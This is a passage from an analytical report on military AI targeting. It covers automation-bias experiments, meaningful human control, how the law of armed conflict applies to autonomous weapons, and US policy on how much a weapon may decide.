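of rounds. Over 12 rounds that is the difference between six agreements and eight, which hardly anyone would notice. A headquarters that logged thousands of reviews could.

### Aircraft silhouettes

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries 7 or 10 seconds to decide from an aircraft's shape whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. Participants played five practice rounds and then ten real ones. In most of the real rounds, an adviser gave an opinion after they answered, and they could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had finished its testing, and whether it was right.

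People with the least background in AI switched their answers in about 20 per cent of rounds with AI advice. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people who knew a little and fell to 16 per cent among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as beginners' overconfidence in AI. But switching is only a rough measure of automation bias, because people should switch when the advice corrects a wrong answer.

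Kahn and colleagues separated the two when they repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Trials in which they followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
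| Trials counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The first two rows on wrong advice differ because the advice was correct in many trials, so following it could not cause an error. The estimates in the third row also adjust for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The cadets showed less bias on every measure, but the study doesn't show that their training was the reason, because they also knew more about AI and took the test three years later than the public. The public also had good reason to take advice, since their practice score was barely better than guessing.

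The last row probably exaggerates algorithm aversion. The cadets' results cover 516 trials. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, with AI advice in 44 per cent of them, so there should be about 519 trials with AI advice in all. That total includes trials in which the cadet had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. If the 516 trials include them too, the row counts agreement with the AI as rejection of its advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer.

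### Soldiers who discounted the machine

Other recent studies of military participants found little sign of blind trust. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting aid for *Black Box Warfare* (2026) and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if the strike would harm many bystanders. More detailed information removed this difference.

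Shereshevsky concludes that there was no evidence of automation bias, and warns against relying too much on a single study. The comparison mainly measures which source people prefer, so participants could prefer the human officers and still approve too many strikes from both sources.

For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainee officers in Australia 12 short films each of a stranger approaching friendly troops. The trainees controlled a simulated gun and had orders to fire only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some films carried correct AI-style labels, some wrong ones and some none. The labels made no statistically significant difference. In one set of films, trainees decided correctly much less often when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle, and correct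 labels didn't detectably help. With so few participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect. The trainees also knew that the labels might be wrong, and they could see the scene for themselves.

In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military dilemmas, participants often doubted that a machine could understand morality, and none mentioned following it blindly. That is weak evidence against automation bias, since people who defer to a machine may not realise it.

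People may rely on a machine when they can't check its advice and discount that advice when they can see the evidence themselves. That would explain these results, because Holbrook's participants could no longer see the evidence, while the Australian trainees could. The tasks differ in too many other ways to prove that this is the reason, but the possibility matters for an officer who sees only a label and a grid reference and so can't check the machine's advice.

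### From a screen task to a trained crew

Because these experiments assign advice at random, they can show that one kind of advice or display changes people's choices more than another. They don't give the catch rate for a real crew, because participants judged 10 or 12 cases rather than 1,800, and nobody died if they were wrong. Holbrook and colleagues write that their task does not resemble real military procedures and call for tests on people with relevant expertise.

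A trained crew knows its equipment and can ask a colleague, which should help, but it may also be tired, frightened and under orders to trust the system. The advice in the laboratory was often wrong, whereas a reviewer of good software may see hundreds of sound recommendations before a bad one. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation errors with consistently accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varied.

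Suppose better software cuts the share of wrong cases from 10 per cent to 1, but the reviewer becomes less careful as a result and catches only a tenth of them. Of 1,800 cases, 18 are wrong and about 16 pass, far fewer than the earlier 120. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the software, and the reviewer stops only about two wrong cases.

None of these experiments tested a veto over a strike already under way. The typical failure with such a veto is an error of omission, which Kahn and colleagues say their design could not measure.

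### Tracking and tracing

Meaningful human control is the standard that people must keep real influence over each use of force and responsibility for it. Diplomats and campaigners took up the phrase without agreeing on what it required. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offers the most developed philosophical answer. It starts from a theory of personal responsibility in which people control an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own, and extends that theory to people and machines acting together.

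Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's first condition, tracking, requires the whole system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. The test is what would have happened if the facts had been different. If children were at the target, the system would have to detect them and, if their presence would change the commander's mind, change its behaviour too. A system can give the right answer and still fail this condition. They give the example of a program that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and would have called a husky in snow a wolf.

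The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person among the designers and users who both understands what the system can do and recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. The condition is not met if the programmers know the system's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, and the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the system can do.

Having an officer approve each strike can still fail the tracking test badly. In the example of the ten-hour shift, the officer would have approved two out of three wrong cases, so the facts did not change the outcome in most of them. The officer's presence also does not satisfy tracing if neither the officer nor anyone else responsible understands how the software joins its reports.

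A person with a veto can act only on facts that become visible in the last moments, while the weapon can still turn away. The veto setting can satisfy tracing if the person who chose it understood what it would do, even if the officer at the console understands little of it.

Limits set in advance may do better than either. In an empty stretch of sea where only enemy missiles fly fast and low, a weapon that selects targets by speed and height picks the ones the commander wants to hit. When friendly jets start flying home through the same area, speed and height no longer separate friend from enemy, so the weapon's choice of targets no longer tracks the commander's reason for firing. Setting limits in advance gives the commander time to understand the weapon, but there is a lot to understand, including whether the staff could switch it off at once and whether an enemy could tamper with it.

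Some scholars think a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens, while others think careful planning under NATO's existing procedures is enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that control can come long before the attack, but doubt that existing procedures ensure commanders understand what they are releasing. Their approach is better than counting human approvals, but it sets no figure for how reliably a system must respond. It also doesn't rule out wicked uses, because a commander who knowingly launches an unlawful attack with an indiscriminate weapon is still in control.

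Another gap is that the reasons for and against a strike may not favour one answer, as *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) points out. Two well-informed officers might reasonably disagree about whether destroying a launcher justifies the risk to a family nearby. A designer then can't say which recommendation would "respond to the reasons". Such cases seem to call for a person who has more than 20 seconds to decide, and who can explain and answer for the decision.

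### When review makes things worse

Human review can itself cause deaths. Suppose a missile will reach the invented ship in 50 seconds. Each interceptor has a 0.7 chance of stopping it, and firing one and observing the result takes 15 seconds. The ship has time for three attempts, and the missile gets through 2.7 per cent of the time. If an officer takes 20 seconds to approve, only two attempts remain and the figure rises to 9 per cent. If the officer also wrongly refuses to fire at 5 per cent of real missiles, it becomes

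0.05 + 0.95 × 0.09 ≈ 14 per cent.

Against this, suppose the officer catches a third of the friendly aircraft that the software has mistaken for missiles. Whether the review is worth having then depends on how common such mistakes are. For every 1,000 contacts labelled as missiles, the averages are:

| Share that really are missiles | Extra missiles that get through because of the review | Friendly aircraft saved by the review |
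|---|---|---|
| 99% | 107 | 4 |
| 50% | 54 | 183 |

Approving each shot is hard to defend in the first case and easy to defend in the second, unless a missile hit is more than three times as bad as shooting down a friend. The law journal JUSTICE reports that Israel's Iron Dome relies on AI to track incoming missiles and schedule interceptor launches. The Israeli military's principle is that the commander always makes the final decision. When there are only seconds to act, a commander can probably follow it only by setting the limits beforehand.

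People also introduce errors. Kahn and colleagues treat the Vincennes disaster as a case of algorithm aversion, in which the crew overrode a combat system that had correctly identified an airliner. The official investigation only partly supports this, because it describes people mainly misreading correct data under stress rather than considering the data and rejecting them.

Some cases favour taking time to review. Waiting would probably have let the Patriot system correct its label for the British Tornado. Sharma's *Human-in-the-loop Dilemmas* retells how Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, recognised an apparent missile attack as a malfunction. Single cases can't show how often review helps. But the argument for speed applies only when a weapon is about to hit someone, so it is no reason to hurry the review of a planned strike on a building that will still be there in an hour.

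### Giving the reviewer something to check

Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they receive a machine's advice, or giving the advice only on request. Similar measures reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. But Holbrook's participants answered before the robot did, and most still changed their answer when the robot disagreed. Answering first is probably not enough when the evidence is no longer available. The officer reviewing the lorry needs to be able to reopen the original picture and the patrol's full report, and preferably to consult a source that the software did not use.

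Explanations are a less certain remedy. The abstract of *Black Box Warfare*, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports that they reduced aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation. If they did so by raising approval of the software's recommendations, they helped only where those recommendations were sound. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which simplistic or demanding explanations increased misplaced trust.

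Stating the uncertainty helps some people. West Point cadets switched their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser had finished its testing and 4.6 per cent when it had not, while the comparable civilians switched at almost the same rate in both cases. But uncertainty about who a victim is can make people more willing to approve a strike. In five experiments with 2,204 participants, Danielson, Conway and Vonasch (*What I don't know can hurt you*) asked whether a pilot should bomb a dangerous target if the bombing would also kill a bystander. More than twice as many people endorsed the bombing when they did not know who the bystander was as when they knew it was an innocent civilian. A display that reads "identity unknown" may therefore make approval easier, unless the force's rules require the officer to find out more or hold fire.

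Showing sensor faults to the person who approves a strike should be less controversial. The Gettysburg crew trusted faulty displays, and a screen that showed only "no reply" could not have alerted them to the fault. The screen should show whether the contact did not answer, the ship never challenged it, or the interrogator has just failed a test on the ship's own helicopter. A missing reply is evidence about the contact only if the interrogator works. Intermittent faults that occur between tests would still go undetected.

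Limits of place and time reduce the number of hard cases instead of helping someone to judge them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make the same point about self-driving cars, which need not cope with cyclists if they have a separate lane. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each hour that an airliner strays into the area where the ship's weapons may fire by themselves. Over two hours the risk is about 2 per cent, and over a full day it is

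1 − 0.99²⁴ ≈ 21 per cent.

A commander can also cap the number of attacks a weapon may make before it needs fresh permission, which limits the damage from a repeated mistake. A cap could also help with what Shereshevsky considers the more profound risk, that software will produce so many lawful targets that armies attack far more of them than they once could. A reviewer who looks only for errors does not reduce that risk.

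Instructors can try to raise the catch rate by planting known errors among sound cases in an exercise, at a realistic rate, and telling the reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. The cadets' results are encouraging but don't isolate the effect of such practice. Instructors can also use planted errors to estimate a reviewer's catch rate. If a reviewer catches 30 out of 90, the true rate for errors of that kind probably lies between 24 and 44 per cent. Instructors have to choose the errors carefully, because a reviewer who has learned to spot timber lorries may still miss a radio signal attached to the wrong vehicle.

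## What the law of armed conflict requires before an attack

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, requires an officer to do more than confirm that a truck is a missile launcher before attacking it. The officer must also consider who else is nearby, whether the crew is trying to surrender, and whether using another weapon or attacking later would do less harm.

Most of the duties are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Distinction requires each side to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a military objective, if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Precaution requires an attacker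 to check the target, keep civilian harm low and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

### States outside the treaty

The United States, Israel, Iran and Türkiye have not ratified the Protocol, so it does not bind the forces that use many of the systems described so far. Those forces must still obey customary law, the rules that states follow because they accept them as binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate from states to promote the law of armed conflict, has catalogued these rules. Its position paper, *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* (2026), matches them to the Protocol's articles.

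| Duty | Article | Customary rule | Where it arises in the strike chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack only combatants and military objectives | 48 | 1 and 7 | Fix and target |
| Presume civilian status in doubt | 50(1), 52(3) | 6 and 10, in part | Fix and target |
| Spare those who surrender or cannot fight | 41 | 47 | Every step until impact |
| Launch no disproportionate attack | 51(5)(b) | 14 | Target |
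| Take feasible precautions | 57 | 15 to 21 | Every step until impact |
| Cancel an attack that proves unlawful | 57(2)(b) | 19 | Engage |
| Review new weapons | 36 | None listed | Before the weapon enters service |

The Protocol and the general rules that bind all states differ most on doubt. The Protocol presumes that a person whose status is in doubt is a civilian. The ICRC describes the general duty as an assessment of whether there are "sufficient indicators to warrant an attack", and attributes the presumption to the Protocol. A state outside the treaty could therefore argue that it only has to make that assessment.

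Türkiye made a broader reservation in September 2026, shortly before a UN expert group adopted a report on autonomous weapons. According to an automatic UN transcript, its delegate said that accepting the word "must" in the text did not mean accepting the contents as settled customary law.

The treaty's rules on protecting civilians from attack apply to any fighting that may affect civilians on land, including strikes from the sea or air on targets ashore, so they fully cover the valley strike. Other rules govern most combat at sea and in the air, where Article 57 requires only "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian deaths and damage. The invented warship's shot at an approaching aircraft is therefore governed mainly by customary law. Passengers on an airliner are protected under either set of rules.

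### Doubt and the classifier's threshold

Article 52 extends the presumption to objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. Neither Article 50 nor Article 52 specifies how much doubt is enough to trigger the presumption. If the slightest doubt counted, almost no attack on a fighter without a uniform would be lawful, so in practice armies accept some uncertainty. This raises the question of whether a classifier's threshold could set the acceptable level.

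The threshold calculated earlier from the harm of the two errors, 10 per cent in the example, would be a terrible rule for firing at people. It would allow an attack on someone who is almost 90 per cent likely to be a civilian. It would also require less evidence the more dangerous the suspected enemy was, but Article 50 does not weaken the presumption of civilian status for that reason.

A force could set a fixed bar instead, such as 90 per cent. But it would have to apply the bar to each person, because the presumption protects each person separately. Suppose a program lists 1,000 people as fighters and is right about 900. It might be 99 per cent sure of 800 of them and 54 per cent sure of the other 200:

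800 × 0.99 + 200 × 0.54 = 900.

The list as a whole is 90 per cent accurate, yet for 200 people the evidence is little better than a coin toss.

Even a good individual score leaves out legally relevant facts. One person may score 0.95 after weeks of observation, and another may get the same score because the classifier was never trained on that kind of street. The score also doesn't show whether a call to the patrol could settle the matter. Article 57 requires attackers to do "everything feasible to verify" a target, so a high score doesn't excuse them from making a check they have time to make.

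The ICRC goes further and argues that nobody can reduce these assessments to numbers. Its example is a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The theft would look the same on camera whatever the motive, but a thief acting for personal gain remains protected, while one who is helping the enemy takes a direct part in hostilities and loses protection while that participation lasts.

This argument is persuasive about motives but less so as an objection to numbers in general, because an officer who acts on "sufficient indicators" also accepts some risk of error without stating it. A threshold can sensibly serve as a veto, so that the software never recommends an attack that scores below it. When the score is above the threshold, someone still has to consider what it leaves out.

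### Surrender, wounds and parachutes

Article 41 forbids attacking anyone who "is recognized or who, in the circumstances, should be recognized" as out of the fight. That covers people in the enemy's power, people who clearly express an intention to surrender, and people too wounded or sick to defend themselves. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape.

The words "should be recognized" pose a problem for a force whose weapon can't detect raised hands. Arguing that "the circumstances" include what the sensors could detect is a weak defence, because the force chose those sensors, and excusing poor equipment would impose the lightest duties on forces using the least capable weapons.

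The signs of surrender aren't standard either. According to a study by the legal scholar Russell Buchan, cited by the ICRC, Belgium and France are among the states that interpret a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States interpret it as a wish to negotiate. Engineers training a classifier to recognize surrender would therefore get different labels for white flags depending on which country's officers they asked.

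A machine can sometimes use context, though. Article 42 protects a person parachuting from an aircraft in distress but not airborne troops, and the two may look alike as they descend. If a ship's software still has the track of an aircraft that broke up a minute ago, it has good evidence about which kind of parachutist this is, perhaps better evidence than a lookout has.

Using a weapon that can't recognise surrender may also violate Article 40, which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC argues that sending swarms of these weapons against people could, depending on the circumstances, violate this rule because the weapons would keep striking people who were already wounded or surrendering.

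### Military advantage and the value of a target

Military advantage first helps determine what an attacker may hit. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying, capturing or neutralising it would offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A civilian vehicle can meet this test while taking soldiers to the front, as the ICRC notes, and no longer meet it on the return trip.

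The weapon-target assignment formula's value for a missile heading towards the ship is close to advantage in the legal sense, but its value for the launcher in the valley is a much rougher estimate. Destroying the launcher may gain very little once it has fired its last missile and can't get more, but the value an officer entered last month stays the same until someone changes it.

The formula also adds up values that may not be additive. Suppose four enemy radars watch the same air route, and any one of them can close it. Destroying three gains nothing, because the route stays closed until the fourth is destroyed too. A program that gives each radar a value of 10 would count 30 points of advantage for the first three strikes, even if the fourth strike was never going to happen.

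Ten states, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom, maintain that attackers should judge the military advantage from the attack as a whole, and a US manual takes a similar position. The ICRC accepts this for strikes that belong together, such as several against one air-defence system, provided that the whole is a finite event with defined limits. For unconnected strikes, the advantage from each one must justify the harm it causes. Someone therefore has to tell a strike-planning program which strikes belong together, and grouping them broadly enough could justify almost any strike.

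Attackers must weigh the expected civilian harm, including indirect harm they can reasonably foresee, against the expected military advantage. A program that models only the blast around a power station may predict no deaths because it omits the effect of cutting electricity to a hospital. Even perfect estimates of harm and advantage would not settle whether an attack is proportionate, because the treaty does not specify how much civilian harm a given advantage can justify. Anyone who enters a fixed weight for civilian harm therefore decides proportionality in advance for every later attack.

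Software is better suited to a narrower duty. Article 57 requires attackers to choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm, and to pick the least dangerous objective when several offer a similar advantage. Suppose there are two ways to attack the launcher:

| Plan | Chance of destroying it | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Large bomb at noon | 95% | 2 |
| Small bomb at 3 a.m. | 93% | 0.1 |

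A solver that only maximises the chance of success picks noon. If the commander sets it to find the least harmful plan with at least a 90 per cent chance of success, it picks 3 a.m. Two deaths at noon might not be "excessive" for an important launcher, but choosing noon would still be hard to defend if the launcher will be there all night. A planning tool that lists such alternatives could help an officer comply with the law, and one that leaves them out would hide the choice the law requires the officer to make.

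### Who can call off an attack

States have defined "feasible" precautions as those that are practicable in all the circumstances, humanitarian and military. Technology can raise this standard. If a program can search a year of records in a minute for signs that a family lives in a farmhouse, that search has become feasible, and skipping it is harder to excuse.

Some precautions depend on data entry. When one side notifies the other of a medical flight, Article 29 requires the recipient to tell the military units concerned quickly and instruct them on how to recognise the aircraft. If nobody enters that flight in a ship's software, the crew sees only an enemy aircraft that doesn't answer an IFF challenge.

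Under Article 57, an attack must stop "if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military, has special protection, or can't be hit without excessive civilian harm. The duties to verify the target and choose the means fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The sentence on cancellation names nobody, so it plausibly reaches anyone who can still stop the weapon. Who that is depends on the design:

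| Weapon | Who can cancel | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided bomb | The pilot, or headquarters by radio | Release |
| Missile with a camera and a data link | The operator | The last point at which it can turn away |
| Supervised autonomous weapon | The operator watching it | Shortly before each strike |
| Autonomous weapon without a link | Nobody | Activation |

Suppose the weapon in the last row flies over children playing beside the launcher. Its camera records them, but its program has no category for children and nobody is watching. It is unclear whether the danger to them has "become apparent". The ICRC would prevent this situation through design. A user should be able to monitor the weapon and switch it off in time, and a weapon that doesn't allow this must be able to destroy or neutralise itself.

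The ICRC also holds that instructions given in advance are not enough by themselves. A force can't excuse a missing precaution by citing the speed of the weapon it chose if a slower one would have let a person intervene or given time to warn civilians.

There is a dispute about when an attack with an autonomous weapon begins. The ICRC says it begins at activation, because that is the last moment when a person can make an assessment. On this view, the user must be satisfied when activating the weapon that every strike it might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. If the attack began only when a target triggered the weapon, the law would require an assessment when nobody was there to make it. The ICRC's interpretation makes better sense of the treaty, and it gives limits on where and when the weapon operates a legal purpose as well as a practical one.

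### Reviewing a weapon that changes

Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, "means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The article does not prescribe a procedure or require the state to use an outside reviewer or publish the result. Türkiye emphasised in September that each state reviews weapons according to its own obligations. The ICRC considers reviews important for all states, including those that have not joined the treaty.

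The article was written for weapons that stay the same. A reviewer can test a shell and expect others of the same type to behave the same way. According to an event notice on the website of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, legal reviews take place during procurement, but a learning system may be retrained for years afterwards.

To be 95 per cent confident that a weapon picks a wrong target less than once in 1,000 engagements, a reviewer needs about 3,000 independent trials without an error. If the manufacturer then retrains the program, the reviewer has tested a version that is no longer in use. With an update every two weeks, repeating the trials each time would take 78,000 trials a year. The ICRC says that a state must conduct a new review whenever a change affects how the weapon selects or engages targets, and that would include many routine updates. A force could reduce the burden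 by freezing the program between reviews, but known faults would then go uncorrected for longer.

A new setting can disrupt a weapon's performance as much as new software can. The radar classifier that Shaya tested lost most of its accuracy on unfamiliar scenes, though its program hadn't changed. A reviewer assesses a weapon's normal or expected uses, so approval for the desert gives little assurance in a city. A commander who takes the weapon there must still avoid indiscriminate attacks, including any attack with a weapon that can't be directed at a specific military objective. Commanders can do this only if the review lists the conditions the tests covered.

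The ICRC would prohibit any weapon whose user can't understand, predict or explain its output, because it considers such a weapon indiscriminate by nature. It argues that weapons which continue to learn after activation probably belong in this category. It is also sceptical of complex swarms whose behaviour commanders can predict only as a set of probabilities. But gunners have always worked with probabilities, since no one knows exactly where a shell will land, so it matters more whether the probabilities measured in tests still hold where the weapon is used. They mostly do for a shell, but there may be no good reason to expect this of a learned classifier in a new town, or of one that rewrites itself during the attack.

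A program that always gives the same answer to the same picture can still give an unexpected answer to a new one. ICRC (2026), an advocacy paper, therefore wrongly emphasizes non-determinism when it says that AI, particularly non-deterministic AI, "exponentially increases unpredictability".

Software that only recommends targets may never undergo legal review. ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI covers decision-support systems and states that the law applies to all means and methods of warfare. It is less clear whether a program such as Maven is a "means or method" under Article 36. A state that reviews only the bomb leaves out the program, which is less predictable and can influence thousands of attacks.

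### Whether a person must make the judgement

The ICRC holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful, although machines may do technical tasks along the way. It points out that Article 57 addresses those who plan or decide upon an attack, and that people remain accountable for these decisions. A program that judged lawfulness would also be hard to test. Engineers can use photographs of tanks to test whether a program recognises them, but there is no agreed set of right answers about what is "excessive".

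Some legal scholars reply that Article 57 requires an analysis but doesn't specify who or what must perform it. They argue that if a machine could do the analysis at least as well as a tired officer, insisting on the officer would lead to more civilian deaths, and the duty to take all feasible precautions might require using the machine. Russia made a similar argument at a September 2026 meeting to prepare for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Its delegate said that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm, that there was no convincing case for further restrictions, and that states should choose their own forms of human control.

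The law of armed conflict regulates the attacker's conduct as well as the results, although there is a serious argument for judging attacks by their results. An attacker who never checked the target can break the law even if nobody is hurt, and some attacks that kill civilians are lawful. Queguiner, writing in the ICRC's journal, describes precautions as "clear standards of conduct" whose flexible wording allows for inevitable mistakes.

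A low error rate alone can't establish compliance, because the law also requires a force to take feasible precautions. Suppose one force hits the wrong target in 1 per cent of its strikes, having skipped a two-minute check that would have caught half of those errors. Another does everything feasible and still hits the wrong target in 2 per cent. The first force has the better record, but it may be the one breaking the law. This doesn't rule out machines, because a machine could perform the check.

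Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair of the UN expert group asked delegations whether the law always requires direct control or oversight while a system selects and engages a target, or whether human judgement can come earlier. Türkiye says that the law doesn't require constant, direct control. The ICRC also allows judgement to come before activation, but only under limits strict enough for the user to foresee what the weapon might strike. A person always activates the weapon, so the dispute is largely about how much a commander can foresee. In 2019 the expert group affirmed that human judgement "is essential" for compliance, but it didn't specify when that judgement must occur, so its statement is compatible with either view.

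### Missiles, warships and people

It is easiest to foresee whether an attack will be lawful when the target is a missile. A missile has no crew, can't surrender, and remains a military objective until it hits something. Over empty sea, there may also be no civilian harm to weigh against the advantage of stopping it. According to the ICRC, militaries typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, military radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians and almost always with a supervisor who can intervene. The main legal danger is misidentification, since an airliner keeps all its legal protection even if the software labels it a missile.

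A soldier can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds, and a weapon that selects people by a general profile is unlikely to detect the change. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature. In August 2026, the ICRC objected in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that the draft then under discussion contained neither rule. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that states have since agreed to keep talking until 2028 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

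The ICRC's best precedent is the landmine, a crude autonomous weapon that goes off when someone or something comes close enough. States first tried fences, monitoring and time limits. In 1997 most of them banned mines triggered by people, but not anti-vehicle mines. Supporters of newer weapons can fairly answer that a camera with good software could often tell a soldier from a child, which a mine can't do. But the software would also have to recognize when a soldier had just surrendered, which is harder.

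The proposed rules draw too sharp a line between objects and people. A tank is military by nature, but its crew may stop, open the hatch and climb out with their hands raised. A weapon that recognises only the tank's shape would still strike it. The ICRC claims only that attacks on such objects carry a lower risk, which is right. It also calls for supervision and a way to switch the weapon off, but these would save the crew only if the link to the weapon still worked and someone was watching the hatch.

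## Rules on how much a weapon may decide

The law of armed conflict governs every attack, but it doesn't specify which decisions in the strike chain a machine may make alone. Governments have tried to settle this in their own policies and in talks in Geneva on common rules. The most detailed public policy is probably the 2023 US directive, which defines semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons.

### What the US directive requires

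The Department of Defense must design both kinds of weapon so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive doesn't define the phrase. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level changes with the weapon's operating environment. That is reasonable, since a strike in a town calls for more thought than a shot at a missile ten seconds from hitting a ship. But the vagueness also makes it hard to prove that any particular level was inappropriate.

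Testing must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator for more input. Its display must distinguish the operator's actions from the system's and show the system's status. The crew of the Gettysburg needed that status information when their IFF was failing. Once the weapon is in service, testers check that software changes have not damaged its safety features.

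The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not to the lowest possible level, and it gives no number for "acceptable". Carrying out the directive's duties also requires people, and the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut funding for its operational testing office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

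An autonomous weapon normally needs senior approval before formal development and again before fielding. Each time, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review it. Before development, they check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. Before fielding, they check test results, training and a final legal review. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, mission, surroundings or targets requires a new review.

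Many weapons don't need this review. With some invented examples, the rules work like this:

| System | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| Missile that homes in on a launcher an officer has selected | No, because it is semi-autonomous |
| Ship's automatic defence against a mass missile attack, with a crew able to intervene | No |
| The same defence with nobody able to intervene | Yes |
| Drone that searches a valley and attacks any launcher it finds | Yes |
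| Jammer that selects enemy radars by itself and does no physical damage | No |
| Planning program that is not part of a weapon | No, because the directive doesn't cover it |

The exemption for supervised defence makes sense against missiles, where delay can sink the ship. It covers only "materiel" targets. The directive leaves the definition of that word to the department's dictionary and doesn't itself make clear whether a crewed aircraft counts. This matters because the Patriot and Gettysburg accidents both involved air defence, and the victims were aircrew. Exempt weapons must still meet the testing requirements.

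The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver doesn't remove the duties to allow for human judgement and to carry out a legal review, which are in other parts of the directive. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver and doesn't require the department to publish it.

### What the directive does not require

The directive does not require a person to approve each strike. The senior reviews exist so that officials can approve weapons that choose their own targets.

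Officials have repeatedly described the policy as stricter than it is. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that existing policy required a human to authorise an engagement. CSIS called this "simply wrong". Five years later, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quoted an unnamed defence official as saying that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". The official may have been describing what US forces do in practice, but they could change that practice without changing the directive.

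The directive doesn't ban any type of weapon either. When it came out, Breaking Defense quoted a description of it as "not a major policy change" and as prohibiting no particular weapon system. According to Just Security, though, the natural reading of the directive is that US forces don't currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons. It adds that no report contradicts this, but that the Pentagon has never said so directly. The text supports only the conclusion that such a weapon needs permission, which the department could give without announcing it.

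The largest gap in the rules concerns planning software. Just Security finds it unclear where the rules would place what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan, test and carry out several steps in a row. Suppose such an agent chooses the truck in the valley, writes the strike plan and sends it to an officer, who approves it after 20 seconds. If that approval counts as selecting the target, the missile is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review, even though the software chose the truck.

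Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. This criticism is fair if the directive is meant to take the place of a law, because the department wrote it, grants the waivers and can rewrite it.

### The 2026 revision

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The department does not appear to have announced a new version by early December, although it could have issued one without publicity. The 2023 text remains the latest public version.

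The memorandum gives little indication of what the update will change. It requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A commander could meet that standard by switching off a weapon after a bad strike. The memorandum doesn't use the phrase "human judgment", but it doesn't order the department to remove the phrase from the directive either.

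The memorandum also weakens a possible outside check, the companies that supply the AI. In February the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out over issues including the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. The memorandum tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable or block an AI system that US forces depend on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. According to an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations, the contract rule is widely seen as a response to that dispute. A supplier can still refuse to sell, but it would have little say over how its model is used after the sale.

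Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, told NOTUS that he feared the department would move too fast and take people out of the kill chain. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official and co-wrote the study of aircraft silhouettes described earlier, was less worried. He expects the military to insist on reliable weapons, but would still like Congress to codify the human role in decisions to use force.

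### The Senate's version

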